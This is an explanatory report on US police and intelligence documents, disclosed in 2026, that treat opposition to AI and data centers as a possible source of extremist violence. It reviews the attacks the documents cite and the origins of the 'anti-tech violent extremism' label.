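# US monitoring of AI and data center critics: the documents disclosed in 2026

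## What the documents are and how they became public

In May and June 2026, journalists in the United States published parts of internal police and intelligence reports that describe opposition to artificial intelligence (AI) as a possible source of extremist violence. The reports come from the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the US Capitol Police, and state and local intelligence offices. Much of the opposition concerns data centers, the large buildings full of computers that run AI systems. People living near existing or planned sites complain of higher electricity bills, heavy water use and constant noise, and many have organized to stop construction.

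The analysts recorded violence and threats of violence, such as gunfire at the home of a city councilman who supported a data center. They also recorded lawful activity, including critical social media posts and public meetings where residents spoke against a project. Civil liberties lawyers want to know why reports about extremism include lawful speech.

### Seven days of disclosures

The first and largest disclosure appeared in the technology magazine WIRED on 26 May 2026, the date given in the OECD's *US Law Enforcement Warns of Potential Anti-Tech Extremism Linked to AI* (2026), an entry in that intergovernmental organization's register of AI incidents. Its author was Daniel Boguslaw, whom Reason, another magazine that publishes him, describes as a freelance investigative reporter on national security and domestic surveillance. He drew on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from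 DHS, the FBI and fusion centers, the state and local offices through which police forces and federal agencies exchange intelligence. In a passage reprinted by IBTimes UK in *Secret Docs Reveal Trump Admin Zeroes in on Data Centers*, Boguslaw wrote that the agencies had begun to watch a "new and worryingly broad category of people and activities." (IBTimes UK also wrote that "we" had obtained the files. This looks like a slip, since the site goes on to quote WIRED's description of them, and there is no sign of a second set.)

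The most detailed second-hand account of the article is *Feds Targeting "Anti-Tech Extremism" as AI Backlash Spreads* in The New American, a right-wing magazine hostile to the monitoring. It attributes the documents to the New York police intelligence bureau, a fusion center in Northern Virginia, and SITE, a private company that sells threat reports to police, among others. Boguslaw connected the documents with National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7), President Trump's September 2025 directive on domestic terrorism.

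The figure of 1,000 pages is the total WIRED collected, and it is unclear from the coverage how many of those pages concern technology or how much of the material the FBI wrote. On 27 May the betting site Polymarket told its followers that the FBI was warning of rising "anti-tech extremism," but most of the passages that other outlets repeated from WIRED's article come from New York's police or from regional fusion centers.

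On 28 May, Ken Klippenstein described a single document from a different branch of government in *New Intel Bureau Eyes AI Data Center Critics*. It was an internal "intelligence note" that the US Capitol Police had produced in April about threats and attacks linked to grievances over data centers. Klippenstein, who publishes his own national security newsletter, credited Boguslaw with supplying the note.

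The third disclosure came on 1 June, when the nonprofit news site The Intercept published *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI*. The article is about a bulletin that the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, a fusion center inside the Philadelphia Police Department, had sent out the previous December. The Intercept obtained the bulletin as part of a larger cache of fusion center documents, but did not say whether that cache overlaps with WIRED's pages.

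The three disclosures are less independent than their publication by three separate outlets might suggest, because Boguslaw was the source of two of them and has worked for the outlet that published the third. The documents themselves are more independent, because different agencies wrote them at different times. WIRED's account includes bulletins that SITE circulated in January 2025, eight months before NSPM-7. The Philadelphia bulletin dates from December 2025 and the Capitol Police note from April 2026. Police were therefore receiving such material for more than a year before the public learned of it.

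Klippenstein's *Feds Target AI Critics As "Foreign Agents"* (2026), published on 23 September, covered a Justice Department warning about people who further the goals of a foreign power. Klippenstein read the warning as aimed at AI's opponents. In October, Chris Hedges interviewed Boguslaw in *How the Trump Admin. Is Expanding the Definition of 'Terrorism'* (2026) about the 1,000 pages and about Boguslaw's later article on DHS monitoring of activists who build technology to counter Flock, a maker of license plate readers.

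### What the public can check

Neither WIRED nor Boguslaw appears to have released the full set. According to The New American, Boguslaw posted screenshots of some of the documents on his newsletter, Deeper States, on 1 June. The Intercept quoted its bulletin at length and reprinted two of its images, a drawing from an anarchist blog and a meme. Klippenstein quoted sentences from the Capitol Police note. For most of the material, outside readers therefore depend on passages chosen by the reporters, and all three outlets are openly critical of the monitoring. Even an accurate quotation may come from a document that is mostly about something else.

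There is little reason to doubt that the documents are real. A columnist for The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) wrote on 7 June that the newspaper had since confirmed the Philadelphia bulletin. Sergeant Eric Gripp, a police spokesman, defended the fusion center's assessments in a statement to The Intercept and did not dispute the bulletin's authenticity. The FBI also did not disown the material when journalists asked about it. The Capitol Police note has the least support because Klippenstein's article includes no comment from the force.

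Accounts differ on how WIRED got the documents. Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of 'anti-tech extremists'* calls them leaked in both its headline and its text, but gives no basis for this beyond WIRED's article. The Debrief, a science and defense news site, attributes them to "Freedom of Information Act Requests and other data." The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records, and the states have similar laws that cover local police. WIRED wrote that it "obtained" the reports, which fits either account.

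The best evidence of how WIRED obtained the documents is that it made its article free to read, which The Debrief says it did because the article rests on records requests. In 2025 the magazine had adopted a policy of dropping its paywall for articles based mainly on such records. If WIRED applied this policy correctly, most of the 1,000 pages came from agencies that released them on request. Some may have come another way. In the Unruly Subjects podcast episode *How Trump and Tech Elites Are Branding AI Resistance as Terrorism*, Boguslaw spoke both of documents he had "received" and of "confidential sources," though he mentioned the sources while explaining how companies pass their worries to the FBI and did not say that they had given him files.

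How a document became public affects how it should be read. An agency that answers a records request reviews the pages and may black out whatever it considers sensitive, so the released version can understate what officials know. A leaker picks documents to make a point. The Capitol Police note cannot have come from a FOIA request to the Capitol Police, because the act does not cover Congress or its police. But the force had sent it to police organizations and fusion centers across the country, and any of them, or a person working there, could have passed on a copy.

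Boguslaw told Unruly Subjects that he started looking after he noticed researchers outside government, at organizations that study extremism, beginning to discuss "anti-technology extremism" as a category. Because officials rely on such researchers, he reasoned that the agencies were probably discussing it too. He also knew that large companies have standing channels for sharing security concerns with the FBI and DHS. This was a sensible way to find a story, but he began with a thesis about how governments turn dissent into a threat, and he chose the passages with that in mind.

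### The agencies and their vocabulary

The FBI is the main federal investigative agency. In a joint report to Congress, the FBI and DHS (2022) describe it as the "lead investigative agency on terrorism matters." Its agents can open investigations and make arrests. DHS, which Congress created after the attacks of 11 September 2001, is a far larger department whose work ranges from border control to protecting infrastructure. Its intelligence office writes threat reports and shares them with state and local police.

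Fusion centers date from the same period. Investigators of the 2001 attacks found that different offices had each held part of the relevant intelligence but had not combined it. Fusion centers were set up to fix this, and there are now roughly 80, where state and local police work alongside federal staff. Through them, a town police officer can send reports to federal agencies and receive federal warnings. State and local governments run the centers, so their quality and practices vary a good deal. Boguslaw complains that the system "collapses the distance" between local and national matters, and that trivial incidents reach federal agencies as a result.

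Analysts at the Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau of the New York Police Department (NYPD), the largest municipal force in the country, wrote the sentence that most of the coverage quotes. They predicted that AI's disruptive effects over the next five years "may fuel large-scale protests that devolve into civil unrest" and violence against technology, especially in big cities. The sentence does not describe an existing plot.

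The Capitol Police protect the buildings and members of Congress. After a crowd stormed the Capitol on 6 January 2021, the force set up an Intelligence Services Bureau so it would no longer depend on other agencies for warnings. Thomas Manger, then the force's chief, said in May 2025 that it had previously been only a consumer of intelligence: "Now we are gathering our own." The bureau is part of a police force with a protective mission, so Klippenstein exaggerates when he calls it Congress's own CIA, though it now sends its reports to police well beyond Washington.

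The documents repeatedly use the term "domestic violent extremist" (DVE). The FBI and DHS use it for a person in the United States who seeks political or social goals through unlawful force, without direction from a foreign terrorist group. Someone who angrily demands at a council meeting that every data center in the country be closed does not meet the definition, because that involves no unlawful force. Much of the argument over the disclosures is about whether analysts follow this definition when they decide whose posts to collect.

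The Philadelphia bulletin is marked "For Official Use Only," a label for unclassified documents that an agency does not want the public to see. The Intercept called the bulletin "confidential," which is fair in the everyday sense, but Confidential is also the name of the lowest level of classified information. Thousands of officers in many agencies can read documents marked "For Official Use Only," and the public can sometimes obtain them through records requests.

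### How many people oppose data centers

Gallup reported in May 2026 that about seven in ten Americans oppose the construction of an AI data center in their area. In a March NBC News poll cited by IBTimes UK, a majority of registered voters said the risks of AI outweigh its benefits. A person can hold either opinion without the other. For example, someone who uses AI every day may still not want a data center nearby.

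Organized opposition is smaller but widespread. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local campaigns, counted hundreds of groups in 42 states that had formed to block construction. WIRED quoted that figure, and The New American repeated it. Good Jobs First, which monitors public subsidies to companies, found that legislators in at least 12 states had introduced bills in the 2026 session to restrict or pause new building. The New American reports 4,313 data centers in the country, with about 1,000 more under construction.

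Critics of the monitoring rely heavily on the Gallup figure. Boguslaw told Unruly Subjects that officials now regard the majority of Americans as a potential security threat, which goes further than the quoted documents do. The published passages are about people who might turn violent, and none of them describes seven in ten Americans that way. The figure still matters, because seven in ten adults is well over 150 million people, almost none of whom will ever attack anything. If analysts treat a common feature of ordinary opposition, such as anger over utility bills or a call for a protest, as a warning sign, nearly everyone who shows that sign will be harmless.

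### What the FBI and DHS have said

When asked about the documents, the FBI said it "investigates individuals who commit or intend to commit violence" and other federal crimes or threats to national security, and had "no additional comment," according to IBTimes UK. The wording is not specific to AI. An FBI official used almost the same sentence in earlier remarks on domestic terrorism, but added that "we cannot and do not investigate ideology" and that the bureau can never open a case solely because of speech or protest protected by the First Amendment.

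Even in the fuller version, that assurance covers only investigations. The disclosed bulletins and notes are different, because an analyst can collect public posts, write an assessment and send it to hundreds of police forces without opening a case on anyone. The Capitol Police, for instance, stated in the April note they circulated that they were not investigating any threat to members of Congress connected with data centers. The FBI's statement could therefore be true without explaining the monitoring.

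DHS had not responded to inquiries when IBTimes UK published its account, and it does not appear to have answered since.

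## Attacks and threats against AI companies, data centers and their supporters

Officials who defend the monitoring can cite serious crimes. In April 2026 someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis councilman who backed a data center, and four days later a man threw a firebomb at the home of an AI executive in San Francisco. In June, federal authorities arrested suspects in an alleged murder plot who reportedly listed data centers among their grievances. The disclosed reports also draw on two older cases, a 2021 plan to bomb a data center in Virginia and killings linked to a small group preoccupied with AI.

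### The April attacks

Ron Gibson, a Democrat on the Indianapolis City-County Council, woke to gunfire shortly before 1 a.m. on 6 April 2026. He said someone fired 13 rounds at his house and left a note on the doorstep that read "No Data Centers." Gibson and his eight-year-old son were not injured. In a statement quoted by Mirror Indy, a local news site, Gibson said the bullets went through the front door and landed a few steps from the table where his son had played with Legos the day before. At a council meeting that evening, he said there were 15 or more shots, according to WIBC's *Councilman Speaks After Shots Are Fired at His Home*.

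The note is the main evidence of motive, and the timing fits it. The previous Wednesday, the city's Metropolitan Development Commission had approved a $500 million data center in Gibson's district. Wu reported in *Shots fired at home of Indiana politician* that residents of Martindale-Brightwood, a historically Black neighborhood with a history of industrial pollution, had protested for months and packed the commission's meeting. Gibson spoke in favor of the project at the meeting. He does not sit on the commission, as Angelo (2026) made clear in *A councilmember backed a data center project*, though some news reports said he had approved the project himself.

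Indianapolis police called the shooting an "isolated, targeted incident" and gave no details of a suspect or motive. The FBI joined the investigation, and Gibson said that Homeland Security had too. Police had arrested nobody by late May, when Klippenstein wrote about the case, and there appears to have been no news of an arrest since. It is unknown whether the gunman lived in the neighborhood, took part in the campaign against the project, or had some other quarrel with Gibson and used the note as cover. The neighborhood group that opposed the data center condemned the attack. The shooting is good evidence that a local official's life can be at risk over a data center, but it is almost no evidence about the people who campaign against them. Police in other states still took notice. MCAC's *‘No Data Centers’* (2026) is a local news story about the shooting that the Maryland Coordination and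 Analysis Center, that state's fusion center, reposted on its website.

At about 4 a.m. on Friday 10 April, a man threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The fire caught an outer gate but did not harm Altman. Police soon arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building. There is much more evidence of motive here than in Indianapolis. Federal investigators say he had written about AI and "our impending extinction," according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), and prosecutors say he carried a list of AI executives' names and addresses (Rodríguez, 2026, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*). Federal authorities called the attack domestic terrorism, according to FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Man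 accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home*. Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty to eight state charges, including two counts of attempted murder, and also faces federal explosives and firearms charges, Courthouse News reported. His public defender says he was in acute psychosis at the time. If so, he may still have sincerely feared AI, but his actions are a poor guide to how others with that fear will behave. In June, police were looking for a woman who might have helped him (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). At a July hearing, apparently the latest step in the case to be covered, a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August. Gunfire also struck Altman's house a few days after the firebombing (Barr, 2026, *Man charged after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail*), but no motive seems to have emerged.

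### Two older cases

Seth Pendley's plot is the only one of these cases that targeted a data center. Federal agents arrested him in 2021, before he could do any damage, and prosecutors charged him with attempting to blow up a site in Northern Virginia. He pleaded guilty that year, and Klippenstein reports that he is in prison in Terre Haute, Indiana. The Capitol Police included him in their April note partly because he claimed to have brought a rifle to Washington on 6 January 2021 and left it in his car.

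Pendley had talked of knocking out much of the internet and provoking a government he regarded as a dictatorship. He was not trying to stop AI, and he was arrested more than a year before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made AI a mass political issue. The case shows that people target data centers over quite different grievances, which is a reason to guard the buildings but does not help an analyst decide which opponents of AI to worry about.

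The other older case involves the Zizians, a small group that grew out of the rationalist community. Rationalists are a loose network of people who write about reasoning and, often, the dangers of advanced AI. WIRED's *US law enforcement warns of "anti-tech extremism" as AI hatred grows* describes the group as cultlike and obsessed with the idea that AI could destroy humanity, and says that prosecutors have charged three members with murder. The group is most often linked to the killings of a landlord in California and a Border Patrol agent in Vermont, both in January 2025.

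These are the only deaths in the American cases here, so they make the danger look much greater. But neither victim worked in AI or had anything to do with data centers, and there is no public evidence that the killers hoped to slow the technology down. The group's beliefs about AI may help explain how its members came to live as they did and cut themselves off from other people, but they do not by themselves explain why these two people died. New York's police analysts nonetheless treated the group as a warning about where fear of AI could lead.

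### The alleged White House plot

Authorities say a group planned to attack UFC Freedom 250, a mixed martial arts event held on the White House South Lawn on 14 June 2026, by setting off explosives over the crowd and then shooting people as they fled. The Miami Herald (2026) reported that data centers were among the group's grievances and presented the plot as the latest sign that anger over AI infrastructure is turning from zoning fights to violence.

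A federal grand jury in Ohio has since indicted eight people for conspiring to commit murder on federal property and to provide material support to terrorists. The murder conspiracy charge carries a sentence of up to life. KESQ's *Calimesa man among eight Federally indicted in alleged plot* (2026) lists the alleged targets as the president, the vice president, other federal officials, the prime minister of Israel, Elon Musk and unnamed "high-value targets." Of those named, only Musk runs an AI company, and he had made many enemies through his work for the Trump administration. KESQ's account of the indictment does not mention data centers.

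If prosecutors can prove their case, this was the most dangerous of the incidents, because it involved several armed people and a large crowd. It also has the weakest connection to AI. A group that wants to kill the president and a foreign prime minister opposes the government as a whole, and data centers seem to have been one of several complaints. No trial appears to have begun, so the evidence about what the members believed and how much data centers mattered to them has yet to come out in court.

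This seems to be the only American case since the disclosures that reporters have tied to data centers. There appear to be no confirmed reports from June to December 2026 of an opponent of AI committing arson or sabotage at a US data center, although minor vandalism at a building site could easily escape national attention.

### Why researchers expect more attacks

Mauro Lubrano, a University of Bath lecturer who studies violence against technology, argues in *War Against Technology* (2026) that the April attacks belong to a longer series that began in November 2025, when anarchists set fire to the construction site of an AI data center in Meudon, France. In January, another anarchist network, the Vulkangruppe, burned power cables in Berlin and cut off electricity to 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses. The network said it was targeting the fossil fuel industry and the data centers that consume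 so much power. In early April, attackers in Italy and France used incendiary devices against a university technology center and against electrical equipment that supplied arms factories.

Lubrano sees some coordination among the attackers, but not a single international campaign. Most are individuals or small separate cells, connected mainly, in his view, by their choice of targets. They attack either people who represent technology or the infrastructure it depends on, and he expects both kinds of attack to continue. Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber," is the obvious precedent for deadly attacks without a mass movement. Acting alone, he killed three people and injured 23 between 1978 and 1996 in a campaign against modern technology.

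Another worry is that others will imitate the attacks. Months before the attack on Altman's home, Moreno-Gama reportedly talked in a podcast interview about "Luigi'ing" technology executives, a reference to Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare. Moreno-Gama allegedly wrote that he had to set an example if he wanted others to kill. Lubrano (2026) reports in *A Silent Escalation* that some people online cheered him on, and that one suggested such attacks should happen every night.

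Local politicians may be in more danger than executives. A large company can pay for guards, and an attacker may then look for someone easier to reach. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* points out that an AI company may be far away while the council member who approved the rezoning lives nearby. In May, The Soufan Center (2026), which studies terrorism, warned of possible violence against election candidates who support data centers. It also noted that groups critical of AI had distanced themselves from the attacks.

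Counterterrorism officers usually look for membership of a known organization, suspicious payments or loyalty to a familiar ideology. The Counter Extremism Project observes that a resident enraged by a planning decision may show none of these. The argument for reading what people post is that an angry public statement could then be the only warning police get. Moreno-Gama's podcast remark is an example, since he named a kind of target and a kind of violence well before he traveled to San Francisco.

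By contrast, the White House investigation began on 10 June when the mother of a 19-year-old suspect telephoned the police, according to the Miami Herald. Two cases are too few to show whether reading posts or waiting for tips from relatives works better. The podcast remark was alarming because it referred to killing executives, so even that case does not justify collecting criticism of AI in general. The Counter Extremism Project recommends that analysts look for a specific target, reconnaissance, the means to carry out an attack and steps toward doing so, and it warns against treating opposition to AI as a sign of danger in itself.

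Lubrano reaches a similar conclusion, although he takes the threat more seriously than most critics of the monitoring. He wants better protection for likely targets and wants the authorities to break up violent networks. He also thinks that treating lawful critics as a security problem would help extremists, who already tell their followers that technology serves surveillance and control. His evidence of a growing threat therefore does not lead him to support the kind of collection the disclosed documents describe.

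### How many attacks there have been

There is no reliable total of anti-technology attacks. Lubrano says no comprehensive database exists, and that researchers have often filed such attacks under other headings, such as anarchism or radical environmentalism. They have frequently classified even Kaczynski as an environmentalist. Lubrano gives counts only for individual groups abroad. The Vulkangruppe has carried out at least 13 attacks in Germany since 2011. Individualists Tending Towards the Wild, a network active mainly in Latin America, has claimed 48, though it has been quieter in recent years.

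The number of attacks in a new database would depend heavily on how it defined anti-technology extremism. Lubrano defines such extremism by its final goal of eradicating technology. Someone who shoots at a councilman's house to stop one building does not obviously have that goal, and neither does someone who fears that AI will cause human extinction but does not object to other technology. Lubrano still includes the Indianapolis and San Francisco attacks, as the work of individuals without ties to a particular ideology. Depending on how strictly his definition is read, there may have been no anti-technology attacks in the United States in April 2026, or at least two.

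The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organization that tracks extremism, makes a distinction that fits the Indianapolis case better. *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026) classifies an incident as "grievance-based" if the attacker wanted to harm or take revenge on particular people, and as ideological if the aim was social or political change. It counts seven grievance-based incidents in 2025, or 9 percent of the total, which implies roughly 80 plots and attacks from all causes that year. Gibson's attacker could belong in either category, depending on whether he wanted to punish Gibson or to frighten officials into rejecting data centers.

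Other movements have attacked American infrastructure far more often. Between 1970 and mid-2025, domestic extremists carried out or planned at least 194 attacks on infrastructure and businesses connected with it. Environmental and animal-rights extremists were responsible for 142, and the far right and accelerationists, who hope to bring about the collapse of society, were responsible for the other 52. The targets ranged from electrical substations to laboratories and car dealerships. In one of the costliest attacks, in 1998, members of the Earth Liberation Front burned part of a ski resort in Vail, Colorado, causing about $12 million in damage. From 2020 to mid-2025, however, far-right extremists and accelerationists were responsible for 31 of the 38 incidents, mostly aimed at the electric grid.

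The comparison has limits. Of the five American cases described above, only Pendley's would count as an attack on infrastructure, because the others concerned people. The April attacks also came after the period these figures cover. Still, if opponents of AI were sabotaging data centers at anything like the rate at which environmental extremists once set fires, many sites would have been damaged by now, and there is no sign of that.

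Environmental sabotage also started slowly, with three incidents in the 1970s, 17 in the 1980s and 60 in the 1990s. Defenders of the monitoring can fairly reply that a low count at the beginning does not guarantee a low count later, which justifies paying attention to the first attacks. But the FBI broke up the main network of environmental arsonists in the 2000s by solving more than 40 crimes that its members had already committed. That success supports investigating arson and gunfire thoroughly, and does little to justify collecting the posts of people who have done neither.

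Threats are more common than attacks, and they seem to be increasing. The Soufan Center (2025) reported in November that online threats to sabotage data centers had multiplied over the previous year. According to the Counter Extremism Project, the Soufan Center's researchers found hundreds of threatening posts but judged them a small fraction of the discussion. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* reports that the FBI has increased its contact with data center operators, and that one supplier described "an incredible uptick" in inquiries about security. Those inquiries reflect companies' fear, which would rise after the April attacks whether or not more attacks were coming.

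The cases support a narrower claim than the NYPD's forecast of civil unrest. Violence with a plausible link to AI or data centers increased in the first half of 2026, from almost nothing to two attacks on homes and one plot with mixed motives. Investigators have not publicly connected any of the attacks to any of the hundreds of local groups that were opposing data centers by the end of 2025.

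## How "anti-tech violent extremism" came to be used as a threat label

The attackers and alleged plotters described above had different motives, and nobody has yet established a motive in the Indianapolis case. NYPD analysts nonetheless use a single term, "anti-tech violent extremism," for violence that stems from hostility to technology. The FBI and DHS do not include the term in their published categories of domestic extremism, although DHS briefly used a very similar one in 2009.

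### The federal categories

The FBI and DHS sort domestic extremists by motive. For about a decade the FBI had 11 categories, including one for white supremacists. In April 2019 it told Senate staff that it had cut them to four, according to The Intercept (2019). FBI and DHS's *Strategic Intelligence Assessment and Data on Domestic Terrorism* (2022), which the agencies gave Congress, lists a fifth for cases that fit nowhere else. The table below condenses its definitions. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

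| Category | What it covers | Anti-technology violence that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Racially or ethnically motivated | Violence arising from bias against a group of people | A white supremacist who attacks the power grid to start a race war |
| Anti-government or anti-authority | Violence by anarchists, militias and "sovereign citizens," who reject the government's legal authority | An anarchist cell that burns a data center as a symbol of corporate power |
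| Animal rights or environmental | Violence to stop cruelty to animals or damage to nature | A saboteur angry about a data center's use of water |
| Abortion-related | Violence in support of either side of the abortion debate | None that is obvious |
| All other threats | Violence from mixed or personal beliefs, including conspiracy theories | A man who attacks an AI executive because he fears human extinction |

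None of the categories is about technology, but the last can cover almost any attack with a political aim. The agencies did not need a new one to record the firebombing of Sam Altman's home. A Pennsylvania fusion center also used an older category for data centers, listing "environmental extremists" among the threats to them in one of the disclosed reports, according to Tom's Hardware.

The word "violent" matters in all of these names. The FBI and DHS told Congress that political activism, strong rhetoric and general philosophical approval of violent tactics do not amount to violent extremism. New York's analysts kept the word in their term. Journalists and researchers often drop it and write of "anti-tech extremism," which could also describe people who only hold strong opinions about technology.

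### What a category does

Federal law defines domestic terrorism but does not make it a separate offense, so prosecutors charge attackers with murder, arson or explosives offenses, whatever threat category an agency assigns them. The FBI and DHS also define domestic terrorism differently. The FBI's definition requires an act dangerous to human life, while DHS's also covers acts that could destroy critical infrastructure, the systems that the government treats as vital. Someone who wrecked an empty data center without endangering anyone might therefore meet DHS's definition but not the FBI's, if the building counted as critical infrastructure.

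Categories have more influence on how the agencies plan their work. FBI headquarters lists and ranks threats at least every two years, and uses the ranking to guide spending and staffing. Each field office then ranks the threats in its own area and writes a yearly plan for dealing with them. The FBI also decides what it needs to know about each priority and sends people to collect that information. DHS has ranked threats in a similar way since 2019 and concentrates its collection and analysis on those near the top. Once a threat has a name and a high rank, analysts across the country have a reason to look for examples of it.

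A terrorism label can also bring investigators more money. After a gunman attacked the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in August 2025, the FBI left the investigation to Georgia's state bureau. Mike German, a former FBI agent at the Brennan Center for Justice, told Yousef (2025) that a domestic terrorism designation would have brought far greater resources. Threat categories can also appear in budgets. A Trump administration budget request describes an FBI-led center with staff from ten agencies that looks for terrorists motivated by listed beliefs such as "anti-capitalism," according to Klippenstein's *FBI’s New Political Pre-Crime Center*.

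Federal classification also brings some protections. An FBI field office needs its chief lawyer's approval to open a domestic terrorism case, and lawyers must review any FBI intelligence report that contains information on domestic terrorism. Those rules do not apply to the NYPD, so an informal label in a local police report could spread with fewer checks than an official federal category.

### The New York police report

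No date for the NYPD report seems to have been published. The report mentions followers of Ziz LaSota, the leader of the Zizians. Few people had heard of the group before the killings of January 2025, so the analysts probably wrote the report after that. Their five-year forecast would then run until about 2030 or 2031.

In the sentence that Hedges read aloud to Boguslaw, the analysts expected hostility to AI to lead first to a "chaotic atmosphere" and then to the protests and unrest, not straight to attacks. In that sentence, they used "may" twice and did not estimate how likely any of this was. The prediction is not absurd, since English textile workers smashed machines in the early nineteenth century when they feared for their livelihoods, and AI could put many more people out of work. But neither of the April attacks began as a protest that turned violent.

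The forecast also gives police a reason to watch lawful demonstrations, because it has protest preceding violence. Spencer Reynolds, senior counsel at the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, objects that agencies have a long history of treating protest and strong opinions as precursors to violence. His remarks appear in *US law enforcement has one domestic target in sight*, the gaming site Attack of the Fanboy's summary of WIRED's article.

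The same summary describes the report's warning about people with "paranoid views regarding AI." The analysts suggested that LaSota's followers might inspire others. The site also says the bureau is watching anyone with such views, but the few words it quotes do not show that.

"Paranoid" is a poor description of the belief most often associated with the Zizians, that AI could destroy humanity, because many leading AI researchers consider this a real possibility. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement, organized by the Center for AI Safety, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, and Altman, whose house was firebombed. An analyst who treated the belief as a warning sign would have to flag all three.

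AI safety researchers disagree about how likely such a disaster is and what to do about it. Most work on testing and controlling AI systems, or on laws to regulate the companies. Some want governments to stop the development of more powerful systems. These are ordinary scientific and political aims. The Zizians combined their fear of AI with strict veganism and LaSota's unusual theories about the human mind. They had fallen out with the main rationalist organizations years before the killings.

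Strong language does not reliably distinguish the two. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, argued in *Time* in 2023 that governments should be willing to bomb a data center that broke an international ban. He was describing how states might enforce a treaty, and he opposes violence by individuals. A search for threats against data centers could still turn up his article.

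Fear of extinction can also motivate violence, as investigators say it did for Daniel Moreno-Gama, who is accused of firebombing Altman's home. The belief is therefore useful to detectives once someone has committed a crime or begun preparing one, but it does little to help police identify a future attacker among the many people who share it.

### Who uses the label

The clearest use of "anti-tech violent extremism" comes from the NYPD. WIRED did not find the term in any public FBI or DHS guide to domestic extremism, and no federal document containing those exact words appears to have surfaced since. In the passages The Intercept quoted, the Philadelphia bulletin uses the general term "domestic violent extremists." The State Department has used a similar phrase about anti-tech movements. The Justice Department warning that Klippenstein covered in September makes a different accusation, that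 of helping a foreign power.

Headlines have often attributed the label to the FBI. Da Costa's *Why the FBI Now Sees “AI Criticism” as Domestic Terrorism* is one example, but the article itself attributes the forecast of unrest to the NYPD and the monitoring of local groups to fusion centers. Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried* also groups federal agencies with local police. Neither article quotes anything showing that the FBI adopted the term, let alone equated criticism of AI with terrorism.

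The FBI may still use a similar label internally. Its ranking of threats is classified, so outsiders cannot check whether it includes anti-technology violence. Public guides are good evidence of how the agencies describe their work to Congress and the public, but weaker evidence of what their analysts write to each other.

The label was only partly new, although WIRED called it a novel grouping. In March 2009, DHS's intelligence office produced the *Domestic Extremism Lexicon*, an 11-page glossary for state and local police that had an entry for "antitechnology extremism," also called "Neo-Luddites." The entry began by defining it as "a movement of groups or individuals opposed to technology." It then said that such groups "have been known to" advocate or commit crimes, and listed university laboratories and computer companies among their targets.

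The glossary's definition for technology was carelessly worded. It began with opposition to technology and mentioned crime only as something these groups were known for, so a peaceful opponent could fit its first sentence. The glossary defined environmental extremists as people who "use violence" to protect nature, which clearly excluded peaceful environmentalists.

DHS withdrew the glossary within hours. A spokeswoman told The Washington Times (2009) that the office had not authorized it and that it had never been "in operational use." The glossary shows that federal analysts had thought of the category at least 17 years before the disclosures, but it is not evidence that DHS spent the following years tracking opponents of technology.

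In December 2024, days after the killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, the same NYPD bureau wrote a report warning that "a wide range of extremists" might see Luigi Mangione as a martyr. Klippenstein reported in *Read the NYPD's Mangione report the media won't publish* that it went to police and counterterrorism offices across the country. Other forces could pick up "anti-tech violent extremism" from reports shared in this way, without any decision in Washington.

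A label that starts inside the FBI can spread even faster. In spring 2025 reporters noticed the phrase "nihilistic violent extremism" in federal cases. The FBI uses it for people who commit violence without a clear political aim. By May the bureau had reportedly opened 250 investigations connected with one such group, and other departments soon took up the phrase, according to Klippenstein's *Trump Agencies Fight War on Nihilism*. That September the FBI's director, Kash Patel, used it before a Senate committee, according to PolitiFact. There is no comparable public record of cases and testimony for the anti-tech label.

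The FBI has also abandoned labels. In 2017 its analysts warned of "black identity extremism," and critics accused them of inventing a movement. The Congressional Research Service's *FBI Categorization of Domestic Terrorism* noted that the FBI had said little about the term's origin and asked whether outside experts had helped develop it. The bureau later stopped using the term. The NYPD has not publicly said where its own term came from or whether outside experts helped develop it.

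### Mauro Lubrano's research

Academics had been developing the idea before the disclosures. One of the disclosed documents, an invitation to a lecture by Lubrano, circulated among fusion centers nationwide. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *Over 1,000 leaked government pages show the FBI and DHS have a new domestic target*, Lubrano's 2025 book treats several groups as parts of one emerging movement, including followers of Theodore Kaczynski, German anarchists, Mexican eco-extremists and the Terrorgram Collective, a far-right online network. There is no public evidence that the NYPD took its term from him.

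Lubrano (2025), in *Stop the Machines*, an article introducing the book of the same name, identifies three old complaints about technology: it threatens people's livelihoods, weakens their ties to nature and to each other, and may endanger humanity's survival. He places extremists among those who make the third complaint. Extremists believe that the existence of modern technology is intolerable, and they have given up on regulating or reforming it.

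In Lubrano's account, three kinds of extremist share this belief for different reasons. Insurrectionary anarchists think a technological elite is building a "prison-society." Eco-extremists hate civilization itself and see their violence as nature's revenge. Eco-fascists believe technology cuts a race off from its land. All of them regard technology as a single system, or "megamachine," that nobody can repair piece by piece. They also expect civilization to collapse, and want individuals or small cells to hasten the collapse by attacking important infrastructure and people.

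By this definition, very few of the people in the disclosed reports are anti-technology extremists. A resident who asks a zoning board to reject a data center is working within the rules, and an AI safety researcher who wants licensing or a treaty is asking for regulation. Lubrano's definition covers people who have rejected both approaches. Others use the term more loosely. Richard English, who has written about counterterrorism, says in an endorsement on the publisher's page for Lubrano's *Stop the Machines* that anti-technology extremism "includes figures as diverse as the Unabomber and those contemporary activists who oppose AI." He may have meant only violent activists, but he did not say so.

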